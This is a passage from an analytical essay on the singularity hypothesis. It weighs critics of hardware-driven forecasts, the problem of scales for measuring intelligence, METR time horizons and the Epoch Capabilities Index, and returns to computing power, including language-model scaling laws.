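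In *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), IEEE Spectrum's special report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description. They wrote that no program came close to passing. AI models now describe pictures well, but Koch and Tononi still deny that ordinary computers are conscious, because their theory bases consciousness on how a machine's physical parts affect one another rather than on its abilities.

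In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by the online magazine Edge in 2000, Lanier complains that programs don't improve as chips do, which he calls the "Great Shame" of computer science. His laptop was far faster than the one he had owned ten years earlier, but the program that indexed his files, which had once taken an hour, now ran overnight. Lanier blames old code that accumulates in large programs, and "brittleness", his word for the way a small error can stop a program. He adds that the work a program has to do often grows faster than its data.

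That last problem can cancel most of the benefit of faster chips. Suppose that computers become a million times faster, which Lanier expected to take about 30 years. If a program's running time is proportional to the size of the problem, it can handle a problem a million times as large in the same time. If the running time is proportional to the square of the size, it can handle a problem only a thousand times as large. And if each added item doubles the running time, as it does when a program tries every combination of yes-or-no choices, the program can handle only about 20 more items.

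Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to outrun such problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He also doubted that a neural network would start to have insights merely because faster chips allowed it to grow. *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, also written for Edge, argues that people wrongly extend Moore's law to things with complicated interfaces to their surroundings.

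Kurzweil replied that nobody who tried to work on a fifteen-year-old computer would call its software better than today's. He noted that a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, while one with 100,000 words cost $50 in 2001. That is a ten-thousandfold gain in words per dollar, or a doubling about every 14 months. But the newer program also ran on much faster chips, so the example does not show how much of the gain came from better software.

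Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development doubled only every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. Between 2001 and 2030, those rates would make programmers 28 times as productive and provide about 500 million times as much processing power for the same price. A 28-fold gain would hardly be enough for programmers to write a mind by hand, so Kurzweil planned to copy the brain's methods instead.

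### Data about the brain and insight into it

The neuroscientist David Linden attacked that plan in a 2011 essay, *The Singularity Is Far*. He agreed that data about the brain were growing exponentially, but thought understanding of biological processes grew only linearly and that Kurzweil had confused the two.

In IEEE Spectrum's special report, the journalist John Horgan found little agreement among neuroscientists about how the brain represents information. Some thought the precise timing of signals mattered as well as the rate of firing, and others emphasised large groups of cells firing together. Nobody knew how the brain encodes memories. The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that the brain also computes at scales above and below the single neuron, which would make the usual estimates of its computing power far too low.

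Kurzweil had answered doubts of this kind in 2001 with the example of the human genome. In 1985 biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it, and many expected the rest to take centuries. If output doubles every year, the work is finished in the fourteenth year. But sequencing is data collection, so the example supports only the part of the argument that Linden accepts.

Kurzweil's other example is more relevant. The engineer Lloyd Watts had built software models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, and a speech recogniser that used them could pick out one speaker against background noise. Building the models took insight as well as data. However, they covered only a small share of the several hundred regions Kurzweil counted in the brain, and speech recognition later improved mainly because engineers trained neural networks on recorded speech.

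### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a broader case against Kurzweil's timetable. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level software could come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from AI research that starts from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

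Their main reason is what they call the complexity brake. As researchers study a natural system more deeply, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress gets harder. Breakthroughs also come at irregular intervals, so they are hard to extrapolate. Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, because the builder would have to know how the parts work together. For example, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight.

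Kurzweil replied a week later in the essay that opens *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen seemed not to have read Kurzweil's 2005 book, written to answer such criticisms, including the charge that software was "stuck in the mud".

Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that such laws "will work until they don't". Kurzweil replied by comparing it to thermodynamics, in which each gas particle moves unpredictably but the gas as a whole behaves predictably. He also repeated his argument that new methods of computing replace exhausted ones. This may answer the objection for hardware, but it doesn't for neuroscience, because nobody has a unit for measuring understanding of the brain as they do for price-performance.

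On software, Kurzweil cited a 2010 report to the US president, which described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made solving it about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it about another 43,000 times faster. This is good evidence that software improves, but Allen and Greaves were asking for programs with new abilities, not faster ways to solve a familiar type of problem.

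Kurzweil's reply about the brain's design is better. Allen and Greaves had argued that evolution and experience refined every neural circuit individually. Kurzweil answered that such a design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes, whereas the genome contains only tens of millions once its repetitions are compressed. The brain must therefore repeat the same patterns many times, and learning adds the rest. This is a strong argument against a separate inherited design for every circuit, but it does not show that the design is easy to understand. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, yet people were still learning how to play it well after more than two thousand years.

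Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. Under his plan, researchers would work out how each type of neuron behaves and how the brain's modules connect, then use what they learned to guide AI. So he accepted that his plan required understanding the brain, which meant the complexity brake could still slow it. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) objected that he seemed to infer that all future difficult problems would be solved because past ones had been.

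Allen and Greaves did not settle the matter either because, as AI Impacts points out, they gave no measure of how fast brain science or AI was progressing, or how far each had to go. Even slow progress might be enough if little work remained.

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) questioned whether anyone had to understand the brain, since people can model systems they do not understand. He was thinking of scanning, but machine learning turned out to be a better example.

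### Programs that computers learn

Machine learning turns computation and data into software, most often by training a neural network, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network to recognise pictures, the computer runs a picture through the formula and compares the result with the correct label. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for millions of pictures. The finished weights are the software, which nobody wrote by hand or fully understands. More computing power allows more weights and more examples, so hardware now helps to create the software that Kurzweil's critics said hardware could not supply.

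The method existed long before computers were fast enough to make full use of it. In 1989 Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, used it to read handwritten postcodes. The breakthrough for ordinary photographs came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network now called AlexNet in a contest to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

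Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards designed for video games, and about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A 1 MIPS computer, the kind that Moravec says AI researchers used until 1990, would have needed about 16,000 years. Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

All this fits Moravec's view that computing power determines how fast AI advances. But fast chips alone would not have been enough to build AlexNet in 1989, because it also needed 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled by hand and some newer techniques for training such a large network.

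In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision first built human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but simpler methods based on search and learning overtook these programs as computation became cheaper. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to program by hand, and that researchers should build methods that can discover them. Allen and Greaves had earlier seen the same complexity as a reason to expect delay.

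The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. They label the data, choose the layout of the network, and design image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn this from scratch. He was right about AlexNet, but networks with much less of this built-in knowledge have since matched the older design when they had enough training data, which supports Sutton.

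Language models need even less hand-labelling. They first learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. This method is Kurzweil's second route, and its success shows he was right that cheap computing would help to produce the software. But the method also depended on text that people had spent decades putting online for other reasons, which better chips could not have supplied.

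Brain scanning contributed very little. Researchers published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986 and of an adult fruit fly with about 139,000 in 2024. Two points are too few to establish a trend, but they give a doubling time of 4.3 years. At that rate, the wiring of the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would follow in the early 2100s. Kurzweil had said that the speed and cost-effectiveness of human brain scanning doubled every year. No one can yet use the worm's wiring diagram to predict everything the worm will do. Allen, Greaves and Linden were right about neuroscience, but it mattered less than they expected because developers improved AI without a detailed understanding of the brain.

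Lanier was right that new ideas were necessary. Language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that faster chips alone would not have produced. But his suspicion that brittleness might be inherent in software looks weaker now, because a spelling mistake that would stop a conventional program barely affects a language model. Pinker's doubt about size also looks weaker, because a transformer is largely a stack of near-identical layers and acquires most of its knowledge of grammar, geography and programming in training.

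### Critics who changed their minds

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had long scorned Kurzweil and Moravec. In a 2007 interview he compared their books to good food blended with dog excrement, because he could not separate the sound ideas from the bad ones. As late as 2022 he called the language model GPT-3 clueless. It had answered "October 2016" when asked when someone had transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time.

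A year later Hofstadter told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected machines to eclipse humans soon. He had not thought networks with such a simple structure could do so much. His new forecast may also be wrong, but it was not one he wanted to believe.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, revised his view more narrowly. In 2019 he published a set of visual puzzles, each with its own rule to work out, because he thought language models relied on memorised patterns. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the much larger models that followed had reached only about 5% by 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new problems, but stressed that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced the same result.

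### Objections in 2025 and 2026

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. LeCun, the best-known critic with this view, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that pursues a different approach, and in September 2026 he still rejected language models as a path to human-level intelligence.

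One of his arguments concerns errors. A language model writes an answer one piece at a time. If each piece has an independent chance e of sending the answer off course, an answer of n pieces stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e at 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 pieces and about 0.005% for 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument has not held up well. Newer models often notice a mistake and go back, so an error need not be final. By late 2026, these models can complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, and their working often runs to far more than 10,000 pieces.

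LeCun's argument about data is harder to dismiss. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second. By that age, a child has therefore received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that text leaves out most of what children learn about the physical world, and that a machine needs an internal model that predicts the results of its actions.

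The comparison is rough, since much of what the eye sends is repetitive. But language models need far more words than a child, who hears perhaps a hundred million by the early teens, while a large model trains on trillions. As of late 2026, they are also most successful in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. They produce new proofs and much of the code at leading AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they only repeat their training data. These results do not show that they could learn to use an unfamiliar kitchen as quickly as a person does.

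Sutton himself argued in a 2025 interview that language models imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and he expects methods that learn from experience to overtake them. Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet, said in the same year that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research. Both still want large amounts of computing power, but they think further progress depends on finding better ways to use it. If so, forecasters can use the price of computing to help estimate when a known method will become affordable, but not to predict when someone will think of a new one.

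## What exponential growth in intelligence would mean

The argument from hardware ends with the claim that intelligence grows exponentially. That claim needs a scale on which "twice as intelligent" means something, but intelligence has no unit that can be counted the way transistors can. Supporters of the singularity often write as if such a scale existed. Thorstad quotes two of them, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set their minimum target at 100 to 1,000 times the human level.

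### Order, intervals and ratios

Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each new model beats the previous one at every task. These results rank the models but do not determine how far apart they are. Someone could use any column of this table to give each model a number.

| Year | s | 2^s | s/(s + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.80 |
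| 5 | 5 | 32 | 0.83 |

Every column ranks the five models in the same order. But the scores grow linearly in the column for s, grow exponentially in the column for 2^s, and level off below 1 in the last column. A scale is ordinal if only the order of its numbers is meaningful, so an ordinal scale can't show whether growth is exponential. The AI researcher Walsh (2016) notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale.

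A change of scale can even produce a singularity. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a chess program whose skill *I* rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If we measure skill as 1/(1 − *I*) instead, the score is 10 when *I* is 0.9, 100 when *I* is 0.99, and infinite when *I* is 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program at 0.901 is only slightly better than one at 0.9.

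Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier proposed a formal scale for intelligence in general. An agent's score is its expected performance averaged over all possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can compute this score exactly. Its maximum is 1, so it cannot grow exponentially for long.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that nobody can tell whether AI is "improving exponentially" without at least an interval scale, on which each added unit is the same amount of improvement. On such a scale, we can say that this year's gain was twice last year's. Celsius is an interval scale, and it would be meaningless to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Percentage growth needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length, money and time do.

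IQ is not a ratio scale, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Testers convert a person's rank among people of the same age into a score with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people. The size of the population also limits how high scores can go. An IQ of 200 would mean roughly one person in 76 billion, which is about nine times the number of people alive. Walsh adds that without regular readjustment of the average, IQ would have risen only slowly over the past century.

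Chess players use Elo ratings, which have a clearer meaning. A difference of D points between two players predicts the odds that the stronger one wins:

odds = 10^(D/400)

A lead of 200 Elo points gives a player odds of about 3 to 1, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 400 gives 10 to 1. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction, and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Thorstad counts steady gains in chess and Go ratings as merely linear growth, but whether they are linear also depends on the choice of scale.

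### Two measures of GPT-4 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5's result is 19% higher than GPT-4's on one widely used measure of AI progress and 61 times as high on another.

The 19% comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Individual benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are of little use for long comparisons because, as Epoch AI explains, models tend to reach the top scores within one to three years. The index therefore combines 41 benchmarks. When several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which one is harder, and these overlaps connect old tests to new ones. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve of the form

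expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's index, D the difficulty of the benchmark and a the steepness of its curve. GPT-5 mini, for example, has an index of 142.0 in one of its settings. It scored 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition but 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. GPT-5 nano, about three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

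GPT-4 has an index of 125.8, GPT-5 has 150.0, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has 167. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number", and the percentage difference between any two values is meaningless. The expected score depends on C and D only through C − D, so adding the same constant to every model's index and every benchmark's difficulty would not change any prediction. The size of a point is also a convention, because doubling every C and D and halving every a would leave the predictions unchanged.

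The factor of 61 comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries each task several times, and a program checks most of the results. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success p to the human time t:

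log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), the task length at which p is one half. METR (2026) estimated it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

Minutes have a true zero, so it is correct to say that the time horizon grew 61-fold. But the figure depends on the tasks. METR had just expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and on the older set the factor was 26. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to a fifth.

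| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 125.8 | 150.0 | 1.19 |
| ECI minus 125.4 | 0.4 | 24.6 | about 60 |
| Time horizon, 228 tasks | 3.5 min | 214 min | 61 |
| Time horizon, 170 tasks | 5.4 min | 138 min | 26 |
| log₂ of the horizon in minutes, 228 tasks | 1.8 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The ECI and the time horizon do not contradict each other, because the same progress can appear as a straight line in ability or an exponential curve in task length. The horizon doubled about six times while the index rose by 24 points, or about four points per doubling. If ability α rises at a steady rate and β stays the same, the formula gives a horizon in minutes that grows exponentially. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated ability from METR's data with a more flexible model. After rescaling, their estimates matched the logarithms of METR's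 horizons almost perfectly.

A 61-fold longer time horizon does not mean 61 times the capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while outside this range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's figures, just over half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 were below 30 minutes.

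Neither measure is intelligence itself. The ECI covers only what its benchmarks test, and the time horizon covers mainly computer work with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, since people who already know a project would be faster. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole.

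### Is the time horizon growing exponentially?

METR fits an exponential curve to the time horizons because it matched the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. METR also rejects a logistic curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown. When there is no visible slowdown, small changes in the data can enormously change the estimated ceiling. Modis had the same problem with world population.

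However, the doubling time has shortened, whereas in exponential growth it would stay constant. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On the older set of tasks, the estimates were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Growth may have sped up once, around 2024, or it may be speeding up continuously. A few unusual models could also explain much of the change, because the expanded task set covers only 11 models that were the best of their time. Jonas Moss argued in a LessWrong post in February 2026 that METR's data are not enough to distinguish between different trajectories. Nguyen and Fithian accept that the horizons have grown exponentially and dispute only what equal increases mean.

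The choice of doubling time matters even for short forecasts. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A year later, the horizon would be about 19 hours if it doubles every 196 days, or about 93 hours if it doubles every 89 days.

The tasks behind these estimates could not show which was right. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model solves nearly every task, it also has too few failures to show at what task length its success rate would fall to one half, so the estimate depends on the curve that METR assumes for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with human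 time at the same rate beyond the range of the current tasks.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

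Time horizons vary greatly between types of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. The trends were again roughly exponential, but METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model's horizon also means little where longer tasks are not reliably harder. Nguyen and Fithian note that this happened with questions about videos, where METR found only a weak link between how long people took and how well AI did.

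### Speed and quality

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Faster chips can make them faster still without enabling them to do anything new.

Walsh, borrowing an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, objects that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them. Hutter similarly observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

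Hutter also examines what happens when an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, speeds up. If its surroundings speed up equally, nothing changes from the agent's point of view. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much it can work out from the same information. Extra thinking time soon stops helping in noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy to learn, but it can help for much longer in chess.

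Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing power grows rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, but he does not find a sharp boundary between them. Extra speed lets some programs find better answers, while others only reach the same answer sooner. If a decision is due in a minute, a program that needs an hour to find the best answer is no use, but making it 60 times faster improves the decision as well as the speed.

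The dog argument is strong against the claim that speed would turn a weak program into a clever one, but much weaker once a program can do a competent person's work. A program a thousand times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours, and the results could matter a great deal even if no single idea were beyond human ability. Bostrom called such a program "weak superintelligence" in 1998 and "speed superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

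The gain would be smaller for work that involves waiting. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a research project is spent waiting for experiments, a thousandfold increase in thinking speed makes the whole project just under ten times as fast. Running many copies of a program also increases the amount of thinking, but Hutter finds no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the decision's intelligence. In 1999 Kasparov won a hard-fought chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players.

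Once programs reach human level, exponential growth in speed would therefore give exponential growth in the amount of human-level thinking. Greater speed alone would not produce a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which Chalmers imagines in a passage Thorstad quotes.

### The 33-million-fold increase

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad uses these figures to argue that if intelligence is proportional to hardware, computers must have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years. He expects many readers to find this implausible, and he asks anyone who accepts it to say what kind of intelligence could have grown that much and why growth in it would have the effects they predict. For example, they would have to explain why a machine twice as intelligent in this sense should be twice as good at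 designing other machines.

Defining intelligence as calculations per second meets the first demand but makes the second very hard to meet. A modern laptop does far more calculations than a computer of 1972 even when it is only playing a film. If intelligence instead means success at difficult tasks, the second demand is easier to meet, but the 33-million-fold increase no longer follows from the number of transistors.

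Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had. The time horizon, which METR introduced a year later, is the best candidate so far. It has grown exponentially, at least for software tasks. But it does not meet his second demand, because nobody has shown that doubling the horizon doubles a model's ability to design better models or do anything else.

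Thorstad suggests that intelligence could instead mean how efficiently an agent learns new skills, a definition Chollet proposed in 2019. This could allow meaningful ratios. If one program needs 1,000 examples to reach a given level of skill and another needs 500, the second learns twice as efficiently. But the ratio may differ for another skill, so a single figure for intelligence would still require deciding how much each skill counts.

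### Measuring effects instead

Forecasters can avoid many of these problems by measuring what AI does. Completed tasks, hours of work and money all have a true zero. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

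The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but it can double only once more before it nears 100%, whereas task length has no such limit. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could manage at a fixed success rate of 23% had at least roughly doubled. This fits METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months, though the estimate is too rough to rule out a faster one.

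OpenAI's measured level is much lower than METR's, however. OpenAI's agents succeeded on slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while METR had already put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the gap to benchmarks using only tasks that a program can mark, which leaves out much of the mess of real work. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a short period for judging a trend, but the difference in level is hard to dismiss.

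An average over all tasks also hides large differences between them. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a company gave its agents more monitoring work, their average success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff. These answers express AI's value in familiar units, but they are opinions about a hypothetical trade.

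Research output is harder to measure because it raises the original problem of units again. METR studied Anthropic's progress between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This compares points gained per year, so it assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as one lower down. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders cannot examine this closely.

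## How much performance each doubling of computing power buys

Once a forecaster has chosen a measure of performance, its growth depends on how it responds to each doubling of computing power. Suppose that computing power C doubles every T years:

C = C₀ × 2^(t/T)

If performance P rises with the logarithm of computing power, every doubling adds the same amount b:

P = a + b × log₂(C)

P then gains b every T years, which is linear growth. If P rises as a power of computing power, every doubling multiplies it by the same factor, 2^α:

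P = k × C^α

P then grows exponentially, with a doubling time of T/α. If computing power doubles every two years, P doubles every two years when α is 1 and every four years when α is 0.5. When α is 0.05, doubling P takes 40 years and a millionfold increase in computing power.

Both formulas can describe diminishing returns. When α is below 1, each extra unit of computing power adds less than the one before, yet P still grows exponentially if C does. A power law with a small exponent is also hard to distinguish from a logarithm. Over a thousandfold increase in computing power, C^0.05 rises by 41% and stays within 2% of a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of C.

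### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. The table shows their findings. The weather row covers the US weather agency's temperature forecasts for three days ahead. The protein score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

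| Field | Observations | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 73 | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 74 | 49% |
| Weather | 22 | error smaller by 0.33°F | 0.1°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points | 2.0 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 13 | 85% |

Chess programs show why returns to computing power can be logarithmic. A program searches a tree of possible moves, and if each player has ten choices at every turn, looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million. Each extra move takes ten times as much computation. Returns diminish less steeply in weather models. Halving the size of their grid cells in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation, so resolution rises as the cube root of computing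 power.

The statistics alone cannot show that computing power caused these gains, because programmers were improving their methods during the same years. Thompson and colleagues rely instead on engineers' experiments, such as the weather agency's tests of whether a longer run gives a better forecast. For chess, the builders of Deep Blue had estimated a gain of about 200 Elo points per tenfold increase in speed, which is close to the fitted value of 242. But a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, so better algorithms could have replaced most of Deep Blue's hardware.

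The protein and oil estimates are much less reliable. Only five of the protein models had usable data on computation, and two of those were versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which also introduced new methods. In the oil data, the chance of drilling a successful well would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year if computing power had stayed constant. BP's computing power grew about 70% a year, which the fitted model estimates would have added 10 points a year. These two steady trends nearly cancel, so they are hard to separate, and a small error in estimating one changes the estimate of the other.

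Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear progress takes exponentially more computing power. They also fitted power laws to the same data, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, and these fit about as well. The chess exponent of 0.05 means little, however, because Elo ratings have no true zero, and adding a constant to all of them would change the exponent.

Unlike Elo ratings, odds have a true zero. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 4, so the odds rise as C^0.6, where C is computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, the odds double every 3.3 years, although the rating rises only linearly.

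### Felten and Thorstad on sublinear returns

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against the singularity on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The ratings of the best programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although both hardware and algorithms had improved exponentially. He thought designing better machines might bring similarly diminishing returns. If machine intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, after a long time t it is roughly proportional to t × log(t), which is barely faster than linear growth.

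Readers objected that Felten could have chosen an exponential scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he accepted this but considered Elo the natural measure for chess. The US Chess Federation, for example, sorts players into classes 200 points wide. This makes Elo convenient for organising tournaments, but it does not show that each 200 points represents the same amount of intelligence.

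Felten's other argument does not depend on the scale. If a player makes a mistake on 1% of moves and each game lasts 50 moves, the player makes one mistake every two games on average. The player therefore plays at least half the games perfectly and scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, so a perfect player's rating can be at most about 200 points higher. Felten cited research that put perfect play at around 3,600, and expected programs to level off within a few years. In July 2021 the best program had a rating of 3,547, according to Thompson and colleagues.

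Thorstad takes the results from the five fields as evidence against the singularity hypothesis. He argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear growth in almost every measure of performance. He concludes that if intelligence rises less than proportionally with computing power, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

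This conclusion holds for a logarithm but not for a power law. With an exponent of 0.5, performance rises less than proportionally with computing power but still grows exponentially if computing power does. Thompson and colleagues likewise note that fast enough growth in an input can overcome diminishing returns. The choice of measures also matters, because a protein score with a maximum of 100 could not have grown exponentially for long, however much computing power anyone used.

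Thorstad's argument is stronger against the philosopher David Chalmers, who assumes that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Performance does not rise in proportion to computing power in any of the five fields. Thorstad also considers the reply that performance rises slowly because each improvement is harder than the last. He answers that this does not solve the problem, because something still has to produce the harder improvements.

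### Scaling laws for language models

For language models, researchers have measured returns to computing power more precisely. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and to the data and computation used to train it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next.

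In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss L falls as a power of training compute C:

L = k × C^(−0.05)

Doubling the computation lowers the loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a different formula in 2022, with N for the number of weights in the model and D for the number of pieces of text used in training:

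L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

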